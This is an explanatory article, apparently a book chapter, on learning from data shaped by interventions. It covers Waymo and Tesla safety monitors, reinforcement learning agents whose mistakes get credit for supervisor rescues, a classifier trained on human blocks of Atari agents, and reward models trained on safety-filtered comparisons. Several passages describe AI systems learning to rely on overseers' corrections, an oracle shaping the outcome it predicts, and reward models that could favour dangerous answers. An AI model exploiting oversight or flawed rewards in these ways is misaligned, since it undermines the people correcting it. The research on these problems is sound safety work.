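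Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea by training a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When nobody saw the prediction, each company earned a fixed profit between 0 and 25. When people saw it, the company earned 70% of that fixed profit plus 60% of the predicted profit. A company with a fixed profit of 6 would earn 7.8 after a public prediction of 6.

As intended, the network's error fell to zero on the unread predictions but not on the public ones. An AI trained on public predictions could instead predict 10.5 for the same company and be exactly right, because 70% of 6 plus 60% of 10.5 is 10.5. Its accuracy would not show that the prediction had raised the profit by three quarters.

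The design works only for questions that an automated system can check. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work, which the AI can learn to answer only if somebody tests the treatment after an erasure. The checking system must also be safe from manipulation. People must not respond to an erasure by asking a second oracle the same question, because the first would then predict a world in which they had read the second one's answer.

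Learning is also slow. If 1% of answers are erased, collecting 1,000 training examples takes about 100,000 questions. Erasing an answer can also do harm, as releasing a dangerous command can. If the AI correctly predicts that a dam will fail and the system erases that answer, nobody gets the warning. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a variant in which erasures happen only in the imagined world that the AI uses for planning. This would avoid losing real warnings, but the AI's model of a world where nobody reads its answers would have to be accurate without real erasures to correct it.

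## Self-driving cars with a human ready to take over

When a safety driver takes over and avoids a crash, the log shows a safe journey but not what the car would have done on its own. No company would find out by telling drivers to ignore a random few dangers on the road, the way a payments company can let through a random few of the payments it would normally block. Waymo, a self-driving car company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, tries to fill this gap by simulating the next few seconds as if the driver had not stepped in.

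*Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) applied this method to Waymo's cars around Phoenix, Arizona. The cars drove 6.1 million miles in 2019 with a trained operator behind the wheel, and another 65,000 miles with nobody behind the wheel between January 2019 and September 2020. The report lists 47 contacts with vehicles, cyclists or pedestrians, including very minor ones such as a pedestrian walking into a stationary car. Of these, 18 happened on the road, and 29 happened only in simulations of what would have followed if the operator had not taken over.

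### What the operators prevented

Simulated events account for 29 of the report's contacts (62%). Two of these also happened in a milder form, because the operator took over too late to avoid contact but made it less severe. The log alone would therefore omit 27 contacts (57%) and understate the severity of two more.

The operators' skill hid even more of the serious contacts. Schwall and colleagues judged that 17 of the 47 had at least a 10% chance of injuring someone, and 13 of those 17 (76%) were simulated. Takeovers also changed which kinds of crash appeared in the log:

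| Type of contact | Happened | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Rear-end | 14 | 2 |
| Crossing or turning vehicles | 1 | 14 |
| Sideswipe | 1 | 9 |
| Other | 2 | 4 |

An operator can brake when another car pulls out, but can do little about a driver coming up too fast from behind. In the full list, collisions between crossing or turning vehicles are almost as common as rear-end collisions and much deadlier. They account for 24% of fatal collisions on similar American roads, compared with 5% for rear-end collisions. Someone reading only the log would conclude that the main danger to these cars was being hit from behind.

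### From a takeover to a simulated crash

Waymo can also replay whole journeys with new software. In *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations*, Webb, Smith and colleagues (2020) consider it more credible to simulate only what follows a takeover, because the software really was driving until then. This narrower simulation has four steps, and each depends on an assumption.

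1. **Start from the log.** The simulation begins with the car's recorded position, speed and acceleration at the moment of the takeover. This assumes that the operator's presence had not already affected the situation. If people take more risks around an empty car, a supervised log will contain too few dangerous moments, and the method will predict too few contacts.

2. **Let the software keep driving.** Waymo runs the software version that was in the car that day and feeds it the recorded sensor data. The simulated car has to brake and steer like the real one. If its brakes are too good, it will avoid crashes that the real car would have had. The sensor data after the takeover also come from the path the operator chose, which may differ from the software's path, and this could cause errors in either direction.

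3. **Work out how other people would react.** At first, everyone else moves exactly as they did in reality. If the simulated car never overlaps with anyone, Waymo records no contact. If it does, Waymo replaces the other person's recorded movement with a model of how someone would brake or swerve. Modelled people who react too well will produce too few contacts, and people who react too slowly will produce too many. Since Waymo uses the model only after an overlap, it can also miss a crash in which the other driver would have swerved into the car's path.

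4. **Judge the severity.** Waymo estimates the chance of injury from the speed and angle of the impact and from what the car hit. It counts only the first impact, so it understates the harm when a second one is worse. That happens in about 1% of comparable collisions between vehicles and 5% of fatal ones.

Schwall and colleagues illustrate the third step with a car that slows for a pedestrian on the pavement. The operator sees that the pedestrian is not going to cross, takes over and speeds up again. In the simulation, the car keeps slowing, and the vehicle behind appears to drive into it. If the car had really kept slowing, the driver behind would probably have slowed too.

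An assumption about one other driver could also determine whether a serious crash appeared in the results. In one case, a car was driving the wrong way late at night. In the simulation, the Waymo car stopped and the other car hit it at 29 mph, because Waymo had assumed that the other driver was too impaired or tired to swerve.

### One reaction for every driver

For the published results, Waymo gave each simulated person one fixed reaction. Real drivers' reactions vary, and crashes often happen because someone was looking away. A situation that would have led to a crash 60% of the time without the takeover might therefore count as a certain crash, and one with a 2% chance might count as no crash.

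These errors are unlikely to cancel out. Fewer than 0.1% of takeovers led to a simulated contact, and there were 29 such contacts, so there must have been more than 29,000 takeovers. If one in 1,000 of the apparently harmless takeovers would have ended in a contact, that would add another 29 and double the number prevented by the operators. The true share may be much smaller, since most takeovers had nothing to do with safety. But the overcount can't exceed the 29 simulated contacts, while the undercount could come from thousands of takeovers. Schwall and colleagues suggest giving each outcome a probability as a future improvement.

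Simulations can miss danger entirely if they model other drivers as too careful. *Counterfactual Closing-Acceleration Risk* (2026) describes simulations in which one car brakes and another has to respond. A pilot version with a standard driver model produced no collisions, because the model keeps very large gaps between cars. The researchers then varied the drivers from timid to aggressive to reproduce the short gaps seen in real traffic.

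### Were the simulations right?

Waymo checks parts of its simulator on a closed course, for example by testing whether the real car brakes as hard as the simulated one. Webb and colleagues acknowledge "a fair degree of uncertainty" about how people would react to the car.

Researchers can also compare simulated drivers with real ones. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) reports that its simulator, CrashSim, reproduces the sequence of human behaviour before real crashes more closely than competing methods. Such evidence can make a simulator more believable in general, but it can't show whether a particular takeover prevented a crash.

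A more direct test would use near misses and crashes in which nobody took over. Waymo could start a simulation a few seconds before each one and check whether it predicted what happened. Schwall and colleagues do not report such a test. Even a good result would leave some doubt, because operators may take over in situations that are unusually hard to predict.

The later record of driverless cars offers another check. Waymo reports 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel through June 2026, including 92.1 million in Phoenix. Crashes in which an airbag deployed in any vehicle are the easiest to compare, because they depend less on what each company or driver chooses to report:

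| Phoenix area | Airbag crashes per million miles |
|---|---|
| 2019–20, only crashes that happened (3) | 0.49 |
| 2019–20, with simulated crashes (8) | 1.30 |
| Driverless Waymo cars, through June 2026 | 0.30 |
| Human drivers, Waymo's benchmark | 1.32 |

The 2019 cars look more than twice as safe as human drivers if only the crashes that happened are counted, but about as safe if the simulated crashes are included. Eight crashes are too few for a precise rate, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.6 to 2.6. The comparison is also rough because the human benchmark reflects the roads Waymo used later.

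The later driverless rate is less than a quarter of the 1.30 rate that included simulated crashes. The simulations may have been too pessimistic, but the cars may also have improved. Waymo used the simulated crashes to find and fix faults in its software, so the predictions could have been accurate for the 2019 cars even if later cars crashed less often. The 2026 figure also combines many software versions, covers a different mix of roads, and comes from cars that can ask remote staff for advice. Waymo removed the operators only after judging that the cars were ready, which would also make the driverless rate lower.

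Driverless miles from closer to 2019 would make a fairer test, but there are few of them. At the supervised rate of 46 contacts in 6.1 million miles, the first 65,000 driverless miles should have produced about half a contact. There was one, and Schwall and colleagues chose the end of the period to include it. Waymo (2023) reports that its first million driverless miles included two collisions serious enough to be reported to the police. With only two collisions, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 7 per million miles.

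*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the American road safety institute IIHS, provides independent evidence about the later driverless cars. Over about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, Waymo had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers in the same places. This supports Waymo's claims about its driverless cars, but it does not show whether the 2020 simulations were accurate.

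### Tesla's robotaxis and their monitors

Tesla started a robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025 with about a dozen cars, each carrying a human safety monitor. Tesla had reported 14 crashes to the federal regulator by February 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026). Fortune (2026) estimated that the cars had driven 800,000 miles by mid-January, or about 57,000 miles per crash.

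Whether that is good or bad depends heavily on the human crash rate used for comparison. Fortune used two rates, one crash every 229,000 miles and one every 500,000, which make the robotaxis look about four or nine times worse than human drivers. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) discusses an estimate of one crash every 15,414 miles for human ride-hailing drivers in San Francisco, and criticises it as too high. By that standard, the robotaxis would look nearly four times better. Much of the spread comes from differences in what counts as a crash. In the IIHS study, only 22% of the crashes that self-driving companies reported were serious enough that a person would probably have told the police.

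None of these comparisons accounts for the crashes that Tesla's monitors prevented. Electrek (2026), an electric vehicle news site, argues that the cars' crash rate without monitors must therefore be even worse than the reported rate. This is right if monitors prevent crashes and never cause them. In that case, the cars would have crashed at least once every 57,000 miles without monitors on the same roads and with the same software.

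It is unknown how much more often Tesla's robotaxis would have crashed without supervisors. Adding simulated contacts raised Waymo's total from 20 to 47, but there is no reason to expect the same increase for Tesla. Waymo's operators sat behind the wheel and had special training, and the company monitored them for drowsiness. According to Electrek's *Tesla ‘Robotaxis’ keep crashing despite ‘safety monitors’*, Tesla had moved its supervisors to the passenger seat, where they probably had fewer ways to avoid a crash.

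Tesla began removing the monitors in January 2026. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a blog post critical of the company, counts 24 driverless crashes in nearly 2 million miles through September. That is about one crash every 83,000 miles, which is less often than with monitors aboard.

These crash rates don't show that the monitors made the cars more dangerous. The software may have improved, and both rates rest on few crashes and approximate mileage. Tesla also chose where to drive without monitors. In March 2026, its only unsupervised car in Austin was limited to a small part of the service area, according to Electrek. If a company removes monitors first where its cars perform best, the remaining supervised cars will drive on harder roads, and the comparison will again be affected by confounding by indication, with the monitor as the treatment.

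The driverless figures also show why crash counts are hard to interpret without accurate mileage. Motorhead describes a surge from three crashes a month between May and July to nine in August and six in September. But the total mileage given for late July in *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’* (Compton, 2026) had grown about fivefold by the end of September, so the crash rate fell from roughly one every 42,000 miles to one every 100,000. Tesla's "zero notable incidents" is also hard to interpret, because it depends on which crashes the company considers notable.

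In December 2026, Tesla announced that its robotaxis had driven 10 million autonomous miles. Kothari points out in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that Tesla did not make clear whether this included supervised driving. Without that breakdown, nobody can use the figure to calculate a crash rate for either kind of driving. IIHS notes that American companies have to report crashes, but not how many miles they drive or whether a human driver was present for those miles.

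### Why takeover counts mislead too

Counting takeovers might seem to solve the problem, since it includes the moments that crash figures leave out. But the count depends on the operator as well as the car. Suppose two companies use identical cars, and each company's cars drive a million miles:

| | Cautious operators | Relaxed operators |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes if nobody took over | 10 | 10 |
| Takeovers | 1,000 | 100 |
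| Crashes prevented | 9 | 5 |
| Crashes recorded | 1 | 5 |

The first company's cars are ten times worse when judged by takeovers but five times better when judged by crashes. A company could also cut its takeovers by telling operators to wait longer before stepping in, which would make the cars look more capable while causing more crashes.

Companies may also count different things. Schwall and colleagues include every time the automated driving mode switches off, while some California rules cover only certain takeovers related to safety. Neither count shows how many takeovers prevented a crash. In Waymo's simulations, fewer than one in 1,000 takeovers prevented one.

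Crash reports give a misleading picture of takeovers for the opposite reason. Loynds (2026), in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*, notes that every takeover in Tesla's robotaxi crash reports ended in a collision, but a takeover that ends safely does not produce a crash report.

Some takeovers appear to cause crashes. Motorhead found five crashes in which a remote Tesla operator was driving. In four of them, the operator took control after the car had stopped or could not proceed. Three of the five happened after Tesla began removing the human monitors from its cars, so even a car with nobody aboard may have a human driver. Two of the reports mentioned the remote operator only in the written description and not in the field for the driver, so an analyst who used only that field would have attributed those crashes to the software.

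## Robots and game-playing agents rescued by their supervisors

When a safety driver prevents a crash, the log can mislead the people who judge the car. A robot that learns from such a log can also change its behaviour, because a mistake that people reliably fix looks like a good move.

Many robots and game-playing programs use *reinforcement learning*, in which an AI system (the agent) tries actions and learns to choose those that earn the most reward. The agent often learns a *value function*, which estimates the future reward that follows a state or action. If finishing a task earns 1 and failing earns 0, the value of an action is the chance of success after taking it.

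Suppose a robot arm can pick up a part in two ways. A safe grip leads to success 85% of the time. A risky grip leads to success only 20% of the time if the robot continues alone, but a supervisor takes over after 90% of risky grips and always finishes the job.

| | Risky grip | Safe grip |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 100 | 100 |
| Supervisor takes over | 90 (all succeed) | none |
| Robot continues alone | 10 (2 succeed) | 100 (85 succeed) |
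| Success rate in the log | 92% | 85% |
| Success rate without takeovers | 20% | 85% |

The simplest way to learn an action's value is to average the results that followed it. A robot that does this will choose the risky grip every time. It will succeed 92% of the time while the supervisor is there and 20% of the time once the supervisor leaves. More training under the same supervision won't help, because 92% is the correct success rate when somebody is ready to step in.

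### Proposed and executed actions

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, worked out which learning methods have this problem. In the usual model of reinforcement learning, a *Markov decision process*, the action the agent chooses is always the one that happens. Their *modified-action Markov decision process* adds a function P_A(a | π, s), the probability that action a happens in state s when the agent follows policy π (its rule for choosing actions). When a supervisor overrides the agent, this probability can differ from π(a | s), the probability that the agent chooses a.

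Many agents update their estimates after every step instead of waiting for the final result. The update is

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ × (value of the next step) − Q(s, a)].

Here Q(s, a) is the estimated value of action a in state s, and r is the reward for that step. The learning rate α shrinks as the agent gains experience, and γ discounts later rewards. The methods differ in the value they use for the next step.

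In the example, suppose a risky grip leaves the part hanging loosely. The robot can only carry on, which works 20% of the time. The supervisor can fix the grip by hand, which always works. With no discounting, the methods would value the risky grip like this:

| Method | Value used for the next step | If the log names the executed action | If the log names only the robot's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
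| Q-learning | The robot's best available action | 20% | 92% |
| Virtual Sarsa | The action the robot proposes | 20% | 92% |
| Empirical Sarsa | The action that happens, whoever chose it | 92% | 92% |

Q-learning and virtual Sarsa estimate the chance of success without takeovers. They use the supervisor's repairs to learn about repairing by hand, and the ten remaining attempts to learn about carrying on. Since the robot cannot repair the grip by hand, the repairs do not raise their estimate for the risky grip. Empirical Sarsa includes the repairs, so it estimates the chance of success with the supervisor present.

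The last column shows why the log must record the action that was executed. If the log has "carry on" for all 100 attempts, carrying on seems to work 92% of the time, and no method can correct this.

Langlois and Everitt prove that Q-learning and virtual Sarsa eventually learn the values that would hold without overrides. Whether overrides change the values a method ends up learning depends on which next action its update uses. Earlier researchers had suspected that it depended on whether the method learns about the policy it is currently following, but virtual Sarsa does this and its final values are still unaffected by overrides.

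The proof requires every action to keep happening in every state, which is the overlap condition again. If the supervisor took over after every risky grip, the robot would never carry on after one, and its estimate for carrying on would stay at its initial value.

The model also assumes that the result depends only on the recorded state and the executed action. When that assumption fails, the confounding that distorts medical records can distort a value function too. Suppose the supervisor can see which grips are firm but the robot's camera cannot. She leaves ten firm grips alone, and nine succeed. Q-learning would then estimate the value of carrying on at 90%, and the robot would choose the risky grip over the safe one, even though the log records every action correctly.

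When the supervisor controls the robot remotely, a further difficulty is that the robot could in principle make the same movements. If the repair were one of the robot's own actions, Q-learning would value the risky grip at 100%, because it calculates values as if the robot will make the best available move next. That value is correct only after the robot has learned to make the repair.

Ignoring overrides is a mistake if they will continue after training. Langlois and Everitt tested this in a small grid world where the agent can drink whisky for a minor reward. Once it drinks, random moves often replace its own, which makes the goal harder to reach. The Q-learning agent drank the whisky, while the empirical Sarsa agent avoided it. They point out that Q-learning would also have learned to avoid the whisky if the log had recorded the agent's intended moves, because the randomness would then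 have looked like part of the environment. A developer who records both the proposed and the executed action can later choose which value to estimate.

### Atari agents and a classifier trained on blocks

A supervisor's decisions can also serve as training data. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, tried this with agents learning three Atari games. They defined one catastrophe for each game: moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting one's own defensive barriers in Space Invaders, and dying on the first level of Road Runner.

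For the first 4.5 hours of training, one of the researchers watched every frame of a slowed-down game and substituted a safe action whenever the agent was about to cause a catastrophe. The agent's experience then paired the dangerous action it had proposed with the harmless results of the safe one. The researcher also replaced the reward with a penalty so that the dangerous action would not look harmless.

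The researchers recorded each situation, the proposed action, and whether the person blocked it. They trained a classifier to predict the blocks, and this classifier then replaced the person as supervisor for another 12 to 24 hours at full speed. A classifier trained on outcomes would have had no catastrophes to learn from, because the person had prevented them.

Without supervision, agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. Supervised agents caused none in Pong and Space Invaders. In Road Runner, the death rate fell from 0.005 per frame without supervision to 0.0001 with it, but the agent still found situations that the classifier misjudged.

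For comparison, Saunders and colleagues trained agents that were penalized for catastrophes but not prevented from causing them, and these agents never stopped causing them completely. In Pong, the researchers attributed this to the agent forgetting how bad catastrophes were, so that it had to cause one occasionally to relearn. As the agent became safer, it lost its evidence of danger, as happens when a hospital risk score is retrained on well-treated patients.

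The classifier worked well partly because the catastrophes were easy to define and the person could prevent them at the last moment. In Pong, it also blocked every catastrophe by other agents, including an agent that the researchers had trained to seek catastrophes out. The classifier would need far more examples to learn more varied dangers. Saunders and colleagues estimated that their method would take years of human time in some other Atari games.

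### When a robot's recovery rewards its mistake

In recent robot experiments, a person usually watches the robot practise and takes control when it gets into trouble. HIL-SERL, an influential method published in 2025, adds these corrections to the robot's training data alongside demonstrations and the robot's own attempts. The corrections show the robot how to recover, but if the attempt then succeeds, the robot can also be rewarded for the mistake that made the correction necessary.

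*ReF-HIL* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in Max-Q, another 2026 method. Max-Q trains its value function on the recorded results of whole attempts, so a later human recovery can raise the estimated value of the robot's earlier mistakes, as it did for the risky grip valued at 92%.

Several teams have tried to remove the unearned credit. According to Luo, Wang and colleagues, the PACT method uses successful demonstrations to identify the poor parts of an attempt. It then lowers the value of those parts based on how much higher the value function rates a human's action than the robot's.

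ReF-HIL pushes the estimated value of up to ten of the robot's actions before each takeover below that of a reference action learned from successful human control. The ranking alone could leave both values too low, so ReF-HIL also learns the reference action's value separately and penalises estimates below that level. If a person marks a state as beyond recovery, the method assigns it the value of continued failure.

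The researchers tested ReF-HIL on five tasks with a real robot arm, including plugging in a cable and assembling gears. Its final success rates ranged from 92% to 100% without human help. HIL-SERL reached at most 17% with the same demonstrations and update schedule, though it might have done better with more practice, since the experiments were designed to reward fast learning.

The comparison does not show how much of the improvement came from lowering the value of earlier mistakes. Removing ReF-HIL's value guidance cut success on the hardest task, routing two cables, from 95% to 47%, but this removed both the reference values and the correction for takeovers. In the one cable-routing attempt whose value estimates were examined, the version without guidance greatly underestimated the value of early actions. The robot had completed that attempt alone, so the attempt could not show whether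 rescues had made mistakes look too good.

*ROVE* (2026) describes a simpler way to keep a robot's earlier actions from getting credit for a rescue, tested on a humanoid robot. The reward is −1 for each ordinary step, 0 for success and −500 for failure. If a person takes over, the method adds another −500 penalty to the log partway through the rescue. The value function therefore treats the steps before the penalty as leading to a failure and those after it as part of a successful recovery.

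The timing of this penalty matters because operators need time to adjust to a humanoid's position, and they may hesitate or pull the hand back before making progress. These clumsy movements count as part of the successful recovery if the penalty comes at the start of the takeover, but not if it comes after the adjustment. In a whiteboard-cleaning test with otherwise identical settings, the success rate was 65% with the later penalty and 50% with the earlier one, a difference of three successes in only 20 trials of each.

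### Treating the takeover as the harm

A robot can also learn from takeovers without knowing whether the task succeeded. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) gives the action just before a takeover a reward of −1 and every other action 0, so the robot learns to avoid takeovers. Ignoring discounting, the risky grip would have a value of −0.9 and the safe grip 0, so the robot would correctly choose the safe grip.

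RLIF is based on the idea that people often recognise a mistake more easily than they can correct it. A safety driver who brakes hard to avoid a crash shows that something went wrong, but the car should learn to avoid the situation rather than to brake hard. A real robot arm trained with RLIF learned in 20 minutes to insert a peg with a 100% success rate. It also learned to unfold a cloth with a 95% success rate.

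However, the robot learns only about failures that prompt someone to take over. The safe grip's 15% failure rate has no effect on its value if nobody takes over. A grip that failed every time without prompting a takeover would also have a value of 0.

The method depends heavily on when people intervene. Luo, Dong and colleagues compared simulated supervisors who stepped in when they rated their own action as better than the robot's with others who stepped in at random. On a task that involved turning a pen in a robotic hand, the average score was 78 with the first kind of supervisor and 35 with the second. On a walking task, the scores were 104 and 67. (A score of 100 matches a reference expert.)

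### What makes people take over

Real people seem to follow neither of these patterns. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) asked eight people to supervise a simulated robot on three tasks. The 24 training runs produced about 200,000 steps, and people controlled the robot for about 40,000 of them.

The researchers had separately trained a value function for each task, which they used to score the actions of both the robot and the people. The robot's latest action scored about the same whether or not somebody took over. Takeovers instead followed a longer period in which the estimated chance of success had stopped rising or begun to fall.

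This makes it harder to tell which action was at fault. If a robot makes a mistake and then struggles for several seconds before someone steps in, the action just before the takeover may be no worse than those around it. RLIF can eventually pass the penalty back to the original mistake, because each action's value depends on what follows, but it also penalises sensible attempts to recover.

The people's corrections were also imperfect. Their actions scored lower than both demonstrations and the separately trained policy's actions. In the same situations, the robot's final policy selected different actions with higher estimated values. But the people may sometimes have been following another workable plan, such as grasping an object from the other side. All these estimates also come from learned value functions, which could underrate unfamiliar movements.

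Teegavarapu and colleagues responded by using takeovers as hints about what to explore. Their method, Q-OIL, gives a small bonus to actions taken under human control, which could easily bring back the rescue problem. Suppose a mistake leads to ten steps of human control, each with a bonus of 0.1. If the value function passes these bonuses back to the mistake in full, the mistake gains 1 point, as much as completing the task earns.

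Q-OIL avoids this by learning two value functions. One uses only the task reward. The other adds the bonus for the current step but takes the value of all later steps from the first:

Q_bonus(s, a) = task reward + bonus + γ × Q_task(s′, a′),

where s′ is the next state and a′ is the action that the robot's own policy would choose there. The person's actions receive the bonus, but the mistake before them does not. In simulations, success remained stable as the researchers raised the bonus from 0.01 to 0.5. With a single value function, it collapsed at the larger bonuses.

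Q-OIL also did better than five other methods when four people supervised simulated robots on two tasks. RLIF and HIL-SERL learned neither task in the allotted practice. RLIF's success with the peg and the cloth may therefore depend on the task or on how its operator decided when to intervene.

### Labels that depend on the operator

Takeover labels record what an operator noticed and when, so they can make an action look worse than it is. Suppose a robot succeeds 95% of the time when it approaches an object quickly and 85% of the time when it approaches slowly. An operator who dislikes fast movements takes over in 40% of the fast approaches and 10% of the slow ones. RLIF would assign the fast approach a value of −0.4 and the slow one −0.1, and would therefore choose the slow approach, even though it fails three times as often.

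The label also comes later than the mistake. In *ValueFormer*, Sa, Stulov and Bhageria (2026) worked with a two-armed robot that makes sandwiches. They assumed that operators take about 1.5 seconds to react, so they marked the robot's behaviour as a mistake from 1.5 seconds before each takeover. They left the 3.5 seconds before that out of the mistake detector's training because it was unclear whether the robot had already gone wrong. A separate estimate of progress falls around the takeover and recovers by the time the operator hands back control.

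With the false alarm rate set at 5%, a detector trained only on mistakes that people had marked by hand caught 35% of mistakes before the operator reacted. Training on takeovers as well raised that share to 95% and moved the typical warning from 1.2 to 2.4 seconds before the takeover.

However, the test used takeovers as its record of mistakes. A detector could therefore score well by learning what makes this station's operators nervous, and a mistake that they all missed would not be counted. Sa and colleagues acknowledge that the test measures agreement with the operators. The fixed shift of 1.5 seconds could also be wrong for a slower or more cautious person.

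*How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?* (Yin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) limits the influence of such habits by keeping them out of the value function. Its system, WHIRL, controls a robotic hand. WHIRL learns the value of actions from the task reward and separately predicts whether a person will take over at the next step. The robot's policy is trained to favor actions that have high value and are unlikely to lead to a takeover.

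If the takeover prediction were part of the reward, an operator's dislike of fast movements would lower the value of every action that led to one. In WHIRL, this dislike still affects what the robot does, but a developer can reduce the weight on the prediction or set it to zero without relearning the task values. Yin and colleagues note that the predictor may need recalibration if a new operator is much more or less cautious than the previous one.

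They also gave their only operator a fixed rule, which was to take over only if the robot was about to leave its workspace, had dropped the object or was visibly losing its grip, and to hand back control once the danger had passed. This makes the labels more consistent, but they all still depend on one person's interpretation of the rule.

### Testing without a rescuer

A robot's success rate during supervised practice includes the supervisor's successes. Yin and colleagues therefore disabled the takeover pedal for their final tests. The operator could make an emergency stop but could not correct the robot. They compared WHIRL with a similar system that also learned from takeovers but did not predict them:

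| Task | Without takeover prediction | WHIRL |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up a cube | 25 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Pick up a LEGO piece | 23 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
| Pick up and place an object | 18 of 30 | 27 of 30 |
| Pull open a drawer | 15 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| Open a drawer, put an object in and close it | 12 of 20 | 17 of 20 |

The improvement may not all come from predicting takeovers, because WHIRL also learns to predict the next state, the reward and the end of the task. On two tasks, the researchers kept these predictions but set the weight on the takeover prediction to zero, and the robot then needed help for longer during training. But they measured this by the share of steps under human control, and the operator knew which version was running. Unaided success rates for this version would be stronger evidence.

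Even testing a robot without interventions shows only its overall success rate, not what would have happened in a particular case if nobody had taken over. Researchers can recreate the exact situation and try again in a simulation, but not with a physical robot.

In *FailPoint-X*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) used a simulator to record what happened both with and without a rescue. They first let a simulated robot fail without help. An annotator then marked the period in which each failure seemed to begin, and a computer randomly chose ten moments within it. The simulator restored the robot to each of these moments, and a person tried to complete the task from there, succeeding in 89% of the attempts.

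The operator's nerves and reaction time therefore did not determine when a takeover began. Some human judgement remained, because the same person marked the periods and carried out the rescues.

Li and colleagues then trained robots in different ways and tested how they performed without help when restarted from 384 failures they had not trained on. On the 240 failures in the main comparison, robots trained to copy the human recoveries had a success rate 29 percentage points higher than robots given an equal amount of extra training on ordinary demonstrations. Adding the failed attempts and a value function did not clearly improve the success rate further.

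Extra training on copying recoveries lowered the robot's success rate on the original task by 30 points when it began from an ordinary starting position. Mixing ordinary demonstrations with the recoveries reduced this loss to 16.5 points, but the benefit nearly disappeared under a stricter time limit.

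## Language-model reward models, harm classifiers and action approvals

Developers train and test language models on data that earlier safeguards have shaped. Safety training removes many harmful answers before anyone can compare them with safe ones. A refusal turns a dangerous request into a conversation without harm, and a user who rejects an AI agent's command stops it before it can do damage. Experiments have shown that some of the resulting gaps in the data mislead models. Others probably do too, given how the data are produced, but nobody has measured their effect.

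### What comparing two answers can teach

To train a reward model, developers usually show people two answers to the same prompt and ask which is better. The model gives each answer a score, and training adjusts the scores to fit people's choices. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, give the standard formula:

P(y is preferred to y′) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)).

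Here x is the prompt, y and y′ are the answers, r is the score, and σ converts any number into a probability. If the answers score 3 and 1, the formula gives an 88% chance that a person prefers the first. Scores of 103 and 101 would give the same 88%, because only the difference matters. Developers then train the language model to produce answers that score highly.

A reward model can learn directly how bad a harmful answer is only if the comparisons it is trained on include harmful answers. Suppose a company collects comparisons on dangerous requests using a language model that already refuses them all, and people choose the politer of two refusals each time. These comparisons show how people rank refusals, but not how they would rank a refusal against usable instructions for hurting someone. Overlap fails because safety training kept all harmful answers out of the comparisons.

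Filtering could also teach a reward model to favor dangerous answers. Suppose people usually prefer detailed answers, and a filter deletes any answer whose details would be dangerous. Detail is then an advantage in all the remaining comparisons, so the reward model may score detailed instructions for a dangerous request above a refusal. This would resemble the asthma error, because the filter would hide the danger of detail as intensive care hid the danger of asthma. This is an inference, however, and developers can prevent the error by deliberately including harmful answers in the comparisons.

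### When the person judging also wrote the prompt

Differences between the people judging answers can also confound preference data. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of medical experts, who ask more specialised questions than other users and are happier with answers full of jargon. A reward model trained on their choices could learn that jargon suits those questions, and then favour it when a patient asks one.

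Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested a similar problem with HH-RLHF, a public dataset in which people judged some pairs of answers for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. The prompts used for the two aims are very different. Using artificial labels that another team had added to each pair for the other aim, they varied how often the type of prompt matched the aim used to judge the answers. When the two always matched in training, all three of their reward models scored below 55% on mismatched cases, where guessing would score 50%. Scores improved as the training data included more mismatched cases. Changing the model's design also helped, but could not make up for a complete lack of mismatched cases in training.

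A second experiment used a known reward that gave truthfulness a weight of one quarter and instruction-following three quarters. The researchers varied the correlation between the two in the training data, then tested the models on answers where they tended to conflict. Accuracy on these answers was 64.5% after training on uncorrelated data and 57.8% when the correlation was 0.9. On test data that resembled the training data, accuracy fell only from 69.3% to 67.6%, so a test on such data alone would have missed most of the decline.

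### Correcting a reward model

Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, present CARD, a method meant to remove a misleading feature whose presence is recorded. CARD first separates out the information in a prompt and answer that is statistically independent of the feature, then trains the reward model on that information.

In one test, the phrase "Yes, you are right" usually accompanied the correct answer during training. In another, positive shoe reviews mentioned colour and negative ones mentioned size. The researchers then weakened or reversed these patterns and recorded each model's lowest accuracy:

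| | Agreement phrase | Shoe reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 47% | 31% |
| Earlier method that penalises reliance on the feature | 54% | 34% |
| CARD | 63% | 60% |
| Random scores | 49% | 49% |

Discarding the misleading part explains only some of the gain. On the shoe reviews, the lowest accuracy was 55% for a reward model trained on both parts together, so most of the rise from 31% to 60% seems to have come from the new text representation. Discarding the misleading part did reduce a measure of reliance on colour and size from 0.42 to 0.15.

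Using CARD also requires knowing which feature is misleading. Ng and colleagues prove that this knowledge is unnecessary under certain conditions, including that several people judge the answers and no misleading feature influences all of them. If a confident tone sways every judge, such a tone will look like part of what makes an answer good.

Another approach is to create the missing comparisons, which can supply overlap that ordinary data lack. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) describes using a language model to write pairs of answers that differ mainly in one quality that ought to matter. The rewriting can accidentally change other features. Partly for this reason, the method also attaches pairs of answers to an unrelated question and labels them as ties, to train the reward model not to reward bullet points, for example, when the content is irrelevant.

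### Why more comparisons may not reveal the cause

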